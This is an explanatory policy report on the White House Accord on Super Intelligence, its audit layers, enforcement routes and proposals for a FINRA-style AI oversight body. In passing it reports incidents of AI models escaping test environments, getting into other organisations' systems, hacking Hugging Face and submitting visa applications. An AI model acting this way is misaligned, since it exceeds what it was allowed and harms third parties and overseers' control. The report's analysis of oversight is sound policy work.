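# Whether AI self-regulation can survive election politics and the push for federal rules

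## What self-regulation means and where AI rules stood in December 2026

Under self-regulation, companies write, apply and check their own rules, with no legal duty to do so. As of December 2026, this is the US federal government's declared way of handling the safety of frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) points out that "super intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, the chipmaker Nvidia, and SpaceX, whose AI division is xAI. Trump told reporters that he was seeing "tremendous self-policing" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police'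 AI development*).

Five weeks later Democrats won both houses of Congress after a campaign in which AI was an issue, and many of them want binding rules. Two events will soon test whether self-regulation can still work in the United States. The companies' first deadlines under the accord fall on 31 December 2026, and three days later a new Congress takes office that could replace the whole arrangement with a statute.

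Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described the accord as Washington's response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far. Basu also noted that Anthropic, in a leaked prospectus for its planned share sale, had warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies do not usually give such warnings about their own products while asking the public to let them regulate themselves.

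### The range from self-regulation to direct regulation

There are many options between trusting AI companies and putting a federal agency in charge, although arguments about AI rules can sound as if those were the only two choices. Most of the options in between are familiar from ordinary life.

American film ratings are an example of self-regulation, which Trump calls "self-policing." The film industry's trade association runs the ratings system, and cinemas choose to turn children away from certain films, though no federal law requires them to.

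In co-regulation, the industry drafts or applies the rules and a public authority approves, supervises or enforces them. Television advertising in Britain works this way. The Advertising Standards Authority, which the industry funds, handles viewers' complaints, and Ofcom, the public broadcasting regulator, can penalise a broadcaster that ignores the Authority's rulings. Ofcom's reserve power is a backstop, a public power to step in with rules or penalties when self-regulation fails.

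A self-regulatory organization (SRO) is a stricter version of the same idea. It is a private, industry-funded body with compulsory membership that writes and enforces rules under a government agency's supervision. American brokers that buy shares for the public, for example, belong to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises.

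Under direct regulation, the state writes the rules and its officials enforce them. For example, a drug company cannot sell a new medicine in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it.

You can place any scheme on this range by asking who can punish a company that breaks the rules. For film ratings, it is the trade association and public opinion. For British television advertising, it is a regulator held in reserve; for brokers, a private body backed by law; and for medicines, the government.

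On that measure, the accord belongs at the self-regulation end. Duball wrote in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the country "will stick to a self-regulatory framework". The accord provides for outside auditors, but each company hires its own, and no court will enforce the commitments, which Trump called "morally binding". The label fits less well in one respect, because a White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, meets the signers and agrees deadlines with them. This is a kind of supervision, but the task force has no legal power to punish anyone for missing a deadline.

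The commitments may also not be entirely voluntary. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used its control over exports to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Beier and MacCarthy (2026), in *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, criticized this power as an unfettered and opaque "kill switch". A company that has watched the government do this to a competitor may feel less free to refuse a request to sign a voluntary accord.

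### Three questions and five tests

"Still possible" can mean at least three things, and it is easy to answer one of them while thinking of another.

To set up such a regime, rival companies would have to agree on common rules, bring in the developers that have stayed out, and pay for outside checks while competing with each other. Whether they can do this depends largely on the legislative threat, which is the perceived probability that a binding law will pass if the industry does not act on its own.

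Self-regulation works if developers behave more safely under it than they would have without it. Signatures are poor evidence of that, so it is better to look at what companies did with their earlier promises.

For self-regulation to last politically, voters, Congress and the president would have to leave it in place or build on it. That depends partly on salience, which is how much weight voters give an issue when they decide how to vote, as distinct from what they think about it. It also depends on luck, because a focusing event, meaning a sudden and visible accident or scandal, can push a problem onto the political agenda within days.

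Companies could set up a self-regulation regime that changes nothing they do, and how long a regime lasts may not depend on how well it works. A regime could work well for two years and then collapse after an accident at a developer that never joined it, while a useless one could survive for a decade if voters were focused on other issues.

Mere survival is a low bar, then. For a self-policing regime to be sensible as well as possible, it should pass five tests:

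1. The rules are specific. An outsider who knew the facts could say whether a company had broken one. "Monitor models for safety" fails this test. A rule that no model goes on sale until an outside laboratory has tested whether it helps people to make a pathogen would pass.
2. Somebody outside the company checks. The checker needs enough access to find problems and enough independence to report them.
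3. A breach costs something. The cost might be a fine, expulsion from a body that matters, a lost contract, or a published finding that customers act on.
4. The rules cover every frontier developer, that is, every company that builds a frontier model. A developer outside the regime can undercut the ones inside it, and its accidents will damage them too.
5. There is a way to update the rules. AI models change within months, and a rule that made sense for one generation can be beside the point for the next.

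These tests apply to laws as well as voluntary schemes. Beier and MacCarthy, who want a federal statute, ask for much the same things: standards that industry and civil society write together, audits by certified independent groups, and criminal and civil penalties for serious non-compliance. Laws can also fail the tests. Beier and MacCarthy criticise the European Union's AI Act and parts of President Joe Biden's executive order on AI for basing thresholds on the computing power behind a model instead of the risk it poses. Such a threshold is specific and fairly easy to check, but it may go out of date quickly. The demand for specific rules therefore conflicts with the demand for rules that keep up with the technology, whoever writes them.

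### From the 2023 commitments to December 2026

The accord was the second set of safety promises AI companies had made at the White House in a little over three years. Federal policy changed direction several times between the two, which fits Beier and MacCarthy's description of political and industry leaders as switching between active promotion of AI and either industry-led self-regulation or strict approval before release.

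| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 July 2023 | Seven companies make voluntary safety commitments at the Biden White House. |
| 30 October 2023 | Biden signs Executive Order 14110 on AI. |
| 20 January 2025 | Trump revokes Biden's order on his first day back in office. |
| July 2025 | The Trump administration publishes its AI Action Plan, which promises fewer regulatory obstacles. |
| December 2025 | Trump signs Executive Order 14365, aimed at state AI laws. |
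| March 2026 | The White House sends Congress recommendations in a National AI Policy Framework. |
| May 2026 | The administration considers requiring government clearance before some frontier models are released. |
| June 2026 | The Commerce Department uses export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models. |
| By late July 2026 | Illinois enacts the first requirement for annual outside audits of large AI models. |
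| 29 September 2026 | Trump and six companies sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. |
| 3 November 2026 | Democrats win both houses of Congress. |
| 3–6 December 2026 | The White House publishes the accord's first deadlines; the pledges remain voluntary. |

The entries for December 2025 and March 2026 concern preemption, in which a federal law or policy overrides or blocks state laws on the same subject. *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* (2026), an alert from the law firm K&L Gates, describes the progress of that effort up to late May. The December order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to identify "onerous" state AI laws, so that a new Justice Department task force could challenge them. The Justice Department set up the task force in January, but five months after the order, Commerce had still not finished its list, and two other agencies had stalled on their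 assignments. The four-page March framework imposed no obligations and preempted no state laws, but it made clear that the administration wanted one national approach, existing agencies in place of a new AI regulator, and few prescriptive rules.

Previews of Anthropic's Mythos model raised fears that attackers could exploit software flaws much faster than before. By early May, according to K&L Gates, the administration was considering requiring government clearance before some frontier models could be released. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, compared the system to the FDA's reviews. In about two months, the White House had gone from scepticism about prescriptive rules to considering the most demanding form of direct regulation. By the end of September, it had settled on self-policing. These shifts suggest that the president's support may not be enough to keep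 the current arrangement in place.

### The main actors

The White House acts mainly through the Super Intelligence Force. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported on 4 October that Clayton, who chaired the SEC in Trump's first term, would lead the force. CAISI, a separate office in the Commerce Department, tests frontier models under voluntary agreements with developers.

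Congress has so far passed narrow AI laws, such as a 2025 act against publishing intimate images without consent, but has not finished the broad bills. The most relevant broad bill is the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan that would require outside audits of frontier developers.

The companies covered by the accord also helped write it. *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026) summarises reporting that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, started the discussions and circulated wording that ended up in the text. Amazon and Microsoft, which made commitments in 2023, are not among the signers.

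The states have moved faster than the federal government. Illinois built its audit law on earlier laws from California and New York, and Beier and MacCarthy note that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the Illinois law.

Advocacy groups want more than any of these bodies has offered. Team Human, for example, is a public campaign for an international agreement to slow AI down. Hiscott and Hendrycks reported its launch in the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit.

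### The election and the new majorities

Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 House seats on 3 November, where 218 make a majority. *Democrats may still win 3 more House seats* (Skinner, 2026) listed three races that were still open on 2 December: a recount in Minnesota, where the Democrat led by 324 votes, and two runoffs in Louisiana on 12 December. The Democrats' final total will therefore be between 259 and 262. Republicans won the House by 220 seats to 215 in 2024 (Roll Call, 2024), so Democrats have gained at least 44 seats.

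Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats to the Republicans' 44, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Democrats to take control of the Senate in January* (2026). Franzen's list from the morning after the vote showed seven Democratic gains, including Maine, Kansas and Texas, and late results in Alaska and Mississippi brought the total to nine. On 1 December, the party's senators chose Chuck Schumer to lead the new majority, according to CBS News' *Schumer elected Senate majority leader, defeating progressive challenge from Van Hollen*.

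Both majorities are large but fall short of the two-thirds needed to override a presidential veto. Democrats also have no agreed plan for AI. Franzen saw "no single Democratic AI mandate" in the result, and pointed out that an election does not by itself reverse executive policy. Democrats will gain the power in January to investigate, bargain over spending, block the president's nominees and write their own bills.

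On 3 December, one month after the vote, the Super Intelligence Force met the six companies and agreed the accord's first deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that by 31 December each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The commitment on board oversight is weaker, with the White House saying only that each company "will aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance by that date (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, in The Jerusalem Post). Stan also notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Even if every company meets every deadline, the new Congress could therefore spend its first months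 debating AI safety without any audit reports.

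## The case for voluntary self-policing under the White House accord

Mascellino reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) that Trump posted the accord on his social network, Truth Social, as two pages, one of them a page of signatures. It is formally titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Five company heads signed it with Trump: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for his company.

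### The four layers

The signers agree that each company is responsible for developing its own technology safely. They commit to "four layers of controls and audits" (Free Press Journal, *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, 2026).

The first layer consists of "robust internal controls". A company must monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (how well they pursue what their developers and users want) during training and deployment. The controls must cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and stop models from hacking into computer systems. Three signers had recently experienced that last problem. Mascellino notes that Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models got into other organisations' systems after reaching the internet from a test environment. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed testing incidents.

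The second layer is an internal team with the power to check that the controls work and that problems get fixed. The third is an "independent external auditor or evaluator" that makes the same check. The fourth is an independent board committee that receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditors and makes sure the company acts on them.

The accord's system is close to how large companies check their accounts, with internal controls, internal auditors, an outside accounting firm and an audit committee of the board. But an accounting firm tests the books against published standards that its client did not write. Under the accord, the auditor tests whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended. A developer could decide to review a small sample of its model's activity once a month, do exactly that, and pass. The word "robust" should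 rule this out, but the accord does not define it.

The phrase "auditor or evaluator" also lets companies choose which to hire. Auditors usually check whether people followed a process, while evaluators test the model itself, for example by trying to get it to help with a pathogen. A company that hired only an auditor could have its paperwork in order and still have a dangerous model.

The signers also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. They accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into "laws or regulations", and committed to them regardless. Basu called this reference vague, and it gives no date for legislation or event that would trigger it. Both sides of the debate over a statute can use the wording, since the word "eventually" allows for delay and the measures could serve as a first draft.

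Amazon and Microsoft did not sign, which matters because both build their own models and rent out the computing power that other companies' models run on. No Chinese developer signed either, although Americans can download and run many Chinese models.

### The task force and its deadlines

The Super Intelligence Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October 2026. This started a 120-day period for settling how the government should handle AI (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The period ends on 12 February 2027.

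Clayton, the chair, runs a working group on the accord with Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The three vice chairs are Emil Michael, an undersecretary of defence; Scott Kupor, a former venture capitalist; and Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency. Michael's job is to build a system for developers to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards).

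The four leaders told companies that week that late notification and inadequate corrective action "will not be tolerated". Their first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. They also agreed to ask the president's science advisers for a report on AI risk, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability". According to a White House account of the meeting, they did not discuss any new laws or rules. A separate executive order from June 2026 covers government testing of models before release.

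The accord has no dates. The table compares the White House's list of deadlines from 3 December, which Stan reported, with what remains open.

| Layer | Deadline | Still without a date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a roadmap and timeline by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 | When the controls themselves must be working |
| Internal team | Form it by 31 December 2026 | Its first report |
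| External auditor | Hire one by 31 December 2026 | The start, the finish and any publication of the audit |
| Board committee | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance | When the company must fix what the committee finds |

The list also has no date for Michael's reporting system. The order of the deadlines is a little odd too, since each company must hire its auditor a month before it must have any minimum standards for the auditor to apply. The task force has 120 days, which end less than two weeks after the January deadline, so it may have to settle the government's approach with six sets of internal standards and no evidence on whether they work.

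### Speed, China and trust

Trump's case for self-policing is partly about speed. Basu reported that on the morning of the signing, Trump promised not to "stifle" a technology that he expects to surpass the Industrial Revolution. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

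In Washington, the debate about speed is largely about competition with China. If American companies had to wait months for a licence before each release, their Chinese competitors would not. Even Amodei, the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing down, told reporters that the task was to win the AI race "and win safely".

This is a good argument against slow approvals, but a weaker one against making the accord compulsory. The six companies have already agreed to internal controls, a checking team, an outside auditor and a board committee. If these measures do not hold the companies back when they are voluntary, it is hard to see why they would do so under a statute. A supporter of the accord could reply that Congress would add detail to the statute, companies would litigate over it, and the detail would be out of date before the courts had finished. That may well be right, but it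 is an argument for flexible rules, which some laws provide.

Trump also argued that outsiders would struggle to do the job. "It's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models", he told reporters, in remarks that Duball quoted. "They're very complex." He has a point, since developers know their own models far better than any official does. Yet the accord's third layer depends on outsiders doing that work. If they can, a government agency could hire or license them.

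Huang made the commercial case. "Trust and innovation are not in conflict", he said. "Safety is how trust is earned." A bank will not let an AI agent into its systems if it expects the agent to misbehave, so a developer that wants the bank's business has a reason to be careful whether or not the law requires it. This motive probably explains a good deal of the safety work that companies already do.

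Self-policing works less well when the harm falls on people who are not customers, or when customers cannot tell a careful developer from a careless one. In one of the incidents behind the accord, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told NPR that developers make unsafe decisions because they are racing each other, and that the American people bear the consequences. He wants legal liability and regulation.

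The participants disagreed about how much they had achieved. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to the president's leadership, and Basu read this as a claim that the job was done. Amodei signed but told reporters that the accord was only "a start". Zuckerberg, who has never campaigned for a slowdown, used the same phrase. The phrase does not commit either of them to supporting a law, because more meetings and voluntary standards would also count as following up.

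### Soft law when Congress is slow

Aram Gavoor, an administrative law scholar at George Washington University, argues that the realistic tool for AI is soft law, meaning written standards that guide conduct but that no court will enforce. His reasons are that federal agencies are weakened and Congress is slow, so his argument does not depend on trusting the companies.

Plenty of evidence supports both of his premises. On Congress, Duball reported that Mike Johnson, the Republican House Speaker, described consensus as "elusive" and said the proposals of the House's own AI task force, which Congress had not acted on, had been "rendered obsolete" by technical progress.

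In 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes, which makes it riskier for an agency to stretch an old law to cover AI. Staffing is a problem as well. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), an alert advising companies on the new Congress, the law firm WilmerHale expects lawmakers to ask how staff and budget cuts have weakened the federal cybersecurity agency. It expects similar questions about CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, which has been renamed twice, most recently to CAISSI, and has also had changes in leadership and staff.

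Soft law has also been quick in this case. The accord got its first deadlines at a single meeting 65 days after the signing, and Congress rarely amends a statute that fast.

Some of these conditions are the administration's own doing. Trump opposes federal AI legislation, and his administration runs the agencies that have lost staff. "Realistic" here partly means "what this president will accept", though the November election has given Congress new leaders who want to legislate. Weak agencies are a problem for soft law too, because voluntary standards work best when companies believe that somebody could impose something worse, and they have less reason to believe that of an understaffed agency. Gavoor's argument is therefore a good reason to use soft law for now, but a much weaker reason to expect it to work on its own.

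### Who would enforce it

The accord has no enforcer of its own. Trump said "we are going to nab them" when people misuse frontier models, and Duball noted that Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA. But these agencies pursue criminals and foreign enemies. A developer that hires its auditor in March instead of December has not committed a crime, and the accord sets no penalty for doing so.

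The choice of auditors is a separate weakness. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, saw a "giant loophole" in the deal and asked who audits the AI auditors. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance services, so she would gain from a rule limiting the work to accredited firms, but the question is fair. Companies also pay the firms that audit their accounts, but American law makes the auditors of listed companies register with a public oversight board and bars them from selling certain other services to the same client. AI auditors face no equivalent rules. A company could choose a lenient auditor, or drop a strict one after a bad report. A FINRA-style industry body or a government agency could license the auditors or assign them to companies.

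The internal team may also struggle to get executives to listen. On the day of the signing, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed staff warnings about security months before the Hugging Face hack. The accord sensibly has the team report to independent directors, so it can bypass the executives. This will work only if the directors are willing to delay a profitable release.

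### How a voluntary promise can gain legal force

A company that breaks a voluntary promise can still end up in court. If this happened reliably, the accord's lack of a penalty would matter much less.

The best-known way to enforce voluntary promises is deception law. Section 5 of the FTC Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices, and it can apply to a promise that no law required. The FTC treats a statement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. In 2011 the FTC charged Facebook, now Meta, with deceiving users about the privacy of their data. The company settled under an order, and in 2019 it paid $5 billion for violating that order. The case shows that section 5 is powerful but can be slow, because a first violation usually leads to an order, and large fines come only if the company later breaks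 it.

The FTC already applies this reasoning to AI companies. In July 2026 it proposed a policy statement on the accuracy of AI systems (summarised in Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, 2026). In the FTC's view, AI companies have told consumers, openly or by implication, that their systems give the most accurate and faithful output possible. Consumers rely on this, and the FTC estimates that they accept AI output without checking it more than 90% of the time. If a general impression of accuracy can count as a representation, so could a plain statement that an independent auditor checks a company's safety controls.

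However, the FTC is targeting hidden bias in models' output. Under its theory, a developer that adjusts a model's output without adequate disclosure could be deceiving its users, and intending to comply with a state law would be no defence. This could make some safety work riskier. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) warned that companies may struggle to reconcile the theory with state laws and their own responsible-AI commitments.

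The commission has also become more lenient towards AI companies. It set aside a 2024 order against Rytr, whose AI tool could write fake customer reviews, because the order "unduly burdens innovation", as quoted in Olshan's *AI and Consumer Protection*. According to Mintz (2026), another law firm, the commission reasoned that the possibility of customers misusing an AI tool is not enough for a violation. That reasoning does not protect a developer that lies about its own audits, because the developer itself is deceiving people, but the decision suggests that the present commission would want a strong case before it acted.

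The larger obstacle is political. The Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may remove FTC commissioners (*Wiley Consumer Protection Download*, 2026). If the FTC sued a signer over the accord, it would embarrass a president who can fire its members and who compared the deal to a constitution.

Ferguson's two roles could make him either more lenient or tougher on AI companies. As a vice chair of the task force, he has a stake in the accord's success. As FTC chair, he has legal powers that the task force lacks, and he is skeptical of the industry. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that he doubted the sincerity of AI companies that ask for safety rules while seeking antitrust exemptions that would let them agree on limits to development. He might be willing to use his FTC powers against a company that hid an incident from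 the task force.

State attorneys general are a more promising route, because the president cannot remove them. Every state has its own law against deceptive business practices, and many allow fines for a first violation. WilmerHale's *State AG Enforcement Action* (2026) describes attorneys general of both parties as taking the lead while federal enforcement slows in some areas. The FTC's proposed statement is part of a push to override state AI laws, but section 5 probably could not block ordinary deception cases. TechFreedom's *Letter re Deceptive AI Policy Statement Public Comments* (2026), from a technology policy think tank, argued that section 5 "by its terms, preempts no state law". Courts have long upheld state deception laws that do not directly conflict with the federal one. A state would still have to show that the company made its promise to the public and that the promise was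 clear enough to break.

Securities law works in a similar way, with investors in place of consumers. A company that tells investors it has working safety controls, when it knows that it does not, risks lawsuits and action by the SEC. Meta, Nvidia and Google's parent company are already publicly traded, and Anthropic is preparing to go public. But disclosure can also protect a company. Anthropic's prospectus warned of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" and of harm from its models' growing autonomy, and investors who have read such a warning will find it harder to argue later that they were not warned. Investors can also recover only their own losses, so they would have no claim over a safety failure that hurt the public but did not affect the share price.

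Government purchasing could be the strongest tool. Without Congress, the administration could make keeping the accord's commitments a condition of federal contracts. A supplier that broke them could lose its contract, and one that falsely claimed compliance could owe triple damages under the False Claims Act, the federal law against defrauding the government. This is only an option for now, because neither the four layers nor the December deadlines include contract requirements.

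Some lawsuits do not depend on a company having made a promise. Duball described a class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack. The plaintiffs rely on a computer-access law and argue that the models' autonomy is no defence. If they win, developers will have a new financial reason to control their models, with or without an accord.

Lawyers who advise AI companies take these risks seriously. In its November alert, WilmerHale told companies to "think carefully before making voluntary commitments" and to check that each commitment fits what they are telling Congress, regulators and state attorneys general, as well as their duties under state and local law. The firm expects the new Democratic majorities to use hearings and subpoenas to find out how companies test their models before release and monitor them afterwards. A company that praised its auditor in December might have to hand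 over the auditor's emails in March. The advice is sound, though law firms have an interest in stressing legal danger.

Making voluntary promises easier to enforce also gives companies more reason to promise very little. A careful lawyer will change "we will hold a board review by 31 January" to "we will aim to hold a board review by 31 January", and a court can do little to enforce an aim. A statute avoids this problem because companies do not get to choose its wording by themselves.

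### The accord on the five tests

| Test | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Specific rules | Mostly fails | An outsider can tell whether a company has hired an auditor, but not whether its controls are "robust". |
| Outside checks | Half passes | Every signer must bring in an outsider, but the company chooses who it is and how much they see. |
| A cost for breaches | Mostly fails | Any penalty would have to come from other laws, and the federal officials who enforce those laws answer to the accord's sponsor. |
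| Every frontier developer | Fails | Amazon, Microsoft and all Chinese developers are outside it. |
| A way to update the rules | Passes | The signers meet regularly and added deadlines within ten weeks. |

Companies could improve two of these results without help from Congress by publishing their auditors' findings in full. Outsiders could then judge whether the auditor had enough access and independence. A company would lose customers over a bad report, and if it published a false one, state attorneys general and investors would have a clear public statement to sue over. The task force could ask the six companies to do this before its 120 days end on 12 February.

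## The case for an industry body supervised by government

The accord cannot require developers to join, and it sets no penalty for those that join and then ignore it. A self-regulatory organization (SRO) could fix both problems while leaving most of the rule-writing to people who know how frontier models work. The idea won support across the AI industry in the summer of 2026, usually under the name "a FINRA for AI".

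FINRA shows that self-regulation can be strict. It is a private body, but it can fine stockbrokers or bar them from the business for life, and a broker who dislikes its rules cannot join a rival organisation.

### How FINRA works

A brokerage and its brokers must register with FINRA before they can trade securities for customers. Mark Thomas points out in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (2026) that a company selling its shares can choose between stock exchanges with different rules, while brokers have no such choice. But Joseph Hoefer, who works for an advocacy firm, notes in the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) that Congress did not generally require brokers to join a self-regulatory organization until 1983.

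FINRA's member firms pay fees that give it a budget of $1.3 billion, almost as large as the SEC's. It has more than 3,200 member firms, which pay an average of about $400,000 each, although big firms pay far more than small ones.

FINRA writes most of the rules that brokerage firms must follow, including those on record-keeping, fraud and the supervision of staff. It must submit rule changes to the SEC. A minor change takes effect as soon as FINRA publishes it, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse it. A major rewrite first needs public comment and the SEC's approval, which often takes a few months. The SEC can also add to FINRA's rules or delete parts of them.

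FINRA's examiners visit brokerage firms to check that they follow the rules. If the examiners find a violation, FINRA can fine the firm, make it repay customers, suspend it or expel it. The firm can appeal inside FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court.

Thomas, who was a Harvard law student when he wrote the article, argues that AI has the problems this system was built to handle. A developer that spends longer on safety tests releases its model later and loses customers to less careful competitors. If every developer has to run the same tests, the careful one is no longer at a disadvantage. An industry body can also hire people whom the government cannot afford. Thomas later said a good AI engineer costs roughly $1 million a year, and Congress does not let civil servants earn that much.

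### Five versions for AI

Thomas published his proposal in April 2026. In June, Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) linked to his article and renamed the idea the frontier AI regulatory organization, or FARO. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, put forward his own version on 14 July in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*.

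Within days, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan inside the administration (also published by Claims Journal as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*, 2026). At the end of the month, Thomas (2026) followed up with a much fuller design in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*.

| | Thomas, April | Google, June | Hassabis, July | Bessent plan, July | Thomas, late July |
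|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory above limits such as computing power, revenue or research spending | Companies that have developed a frontier model | Developers whose models reach set benchmark scores; voluntary at first | Not reported | Compulsory for developers of models trained with at least 10^26 calculations |
| Funding | Fees from developers | Industry | Mostly industry | Unclear | A charge on suppliers of computing power |
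| Supervisor | A new federal agency | Commerce, Treasury, Energy or another agency | Federal, not named | SEC | An agency built from CAISI, inside the Commerce Department |
| Testing | Extra tests for models above a danger threshold | Yearly audits of procedures; audits of the models themselves later | Review up to 30 days before release | Unclear | Safety tests before any use, including use inside the company |
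| Sanctions | Fines, suspension of a model, a ban on operating | None specified | None at first; later, no US release without a pass | Not reported | Extra tests and monitoring; suspension and large fines mainly from the supervisor |

These proposals share a name but would affect developers very differently. Under Google's version, the early audits would check whether a company had followed its own published safety framework. A company with a weak framework could therefore pass, as it could under the accord's audits. Google would add tougher audits once the FARO had agreed on proper standards, but it sets no date for this.

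Under Hassabis's proposal, the body would start by testing models on cyberattacks, biology and signs of deception. It would update its tests perhaps every quarter and eventually write secret ones, so that developers could not train their models to pass. Participation would be voluntary until the tests were shown to work. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, accepted the practical case for a voluntary start but called for "a clear and precise roadmap" to a mandatory system. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants to skip the voluntary stage. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes his preference as an "FAA for AI", after the federal aviation regulator, that could block a model's release from its first day of operation.

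Another difference, which has had less attention, is that Google and Hassabis concentrate on the period before a model goes on sale, while Thomas's July design also covers models that a developer uses only internally. Thomas's approach is better here because several of the incidents that led to the accord happened during companies' own tests, and a review in the last month before release could have come too late to prevent them.

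### What happened to the Bessent plan

The administration had to satisfy banks, which wanted protection from AI-assisted hacking, and AI companies, which wanted a predictable process after the June export controls on Anthropic and after OpenAI had changed a model at the government's request. According to Claims Journal, the plan would have let both industries help set safety standards. In July it was with Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, and Trump had not yet reviewed it.

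The SEC was a little strange as a choice of supervisor. Kahn wrote that it is the only federal agency with explicit authority to oversee self-regulatory organizations, which would explain the choice, but the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission supervises one for the power grid. The SEC knows a great deal about brokers, but it has very little knowledge of pathogens and lacks the security clearances that some AI tests would require.

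Hassabis told Axios that the "noises" from the administration were "very positive" and that he wanted the body running before the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). Even David Sacks, who dislikes anything resembling a licence for AI models, thought the idea had merit.

By late August, officials had drafted an executive order based on the idea and circulated it within the administration. Work on it then stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. Hess (2026), in *US still pinning down AI approach*, also described the plan as stalled and said the White House was considering a ban on Chinese open models despite objections from Nvidia and other companies.

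The accord followed a month later. Its four layers apply to companies individually, and none creates a shared body with power over its members. When Trump announced the accord, he suggested that about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise", as Rugaber and colleagues reported, but that job went to the Super Intelligence Force, which is part of the government. It is unclear whether the White House has dropped the SRO or only put it aside. The task force could still revive it, but the body Hassabis wants will not exist by New Year.

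### A failed test under Thomas's design

Thomas's two articles are detailed enough to follow a dispute from start to finish. One might begin when a developer's new model scores too high on a biology test, meaning it could help someone make a pathogen.

1. The SRO's technical staff wrote the test, its board adopted the test as a rule, and the supervising agency approved it. All this happened before the model existed.
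2. The high score triggers a further set of tests. The developer may not release the model until it has submitted the results.
3. The new results are also bad. The enforcement staff, who are separate from the people who design the tests, tell the developer to add safeguards or keep the model off the market.
4. The developer objects that the test penalises the model for repeating what is in any university textbook. The two sides try to settle. The developer might agree to block certain answers and take the test again.
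5. If they cannot settle, the SRO holds a formal hearing.
6. The developer can appeal the decision to the SRO's board, then to the supervising agency, then to a federal court.

If the developer releases the model in the meantime, it faces fines and suspension. In April, Thomas gave both powers to the industry body, but by July he expected the supervisor to handle most suspensions after release and most large fines. The supervisor could also act by itself if the industry body did nothing, which should give the body a reason to act.

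Most disputes would probably end at the fourth step. The developer wants to sell its model, the staff want it to be safe, and an extra safeguard often satisfies both.

The appeal to the board is more worrying. Some board members would come from the developer's competitors, who gain from every week that the model stays off the market, so they would have a reason to be unfair when deciding whether the staff were right. Thomas counts this rivalry as a strength because it gives the SRO's members a reason to want the rules enforced, which is true when the SRO decides whether to investigate. His July design reduces the problem with appeals by having all the SRO's members elect the industry's representatives and by giving independent board members a majority of two or three seats.

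Thomas also does not say how long an appeal may take. If a model is out of date within a year, a nine-month appeal is almost as bad for its developer as losing. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, suggests that Congress set fixed deadlines for the agency's review and decide in advance whether a model can go on sale with temporary safeguards during an appeal. For a model that may help people to make pathogens, waiting is surely the safer default, which makes short deadlines even more important.

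### The legal obstacles

American courts let Congress give a private organisation a role in regulating an industry only if public officials keep the final say. Lawyers call this rule the private nondelegation doctrine.

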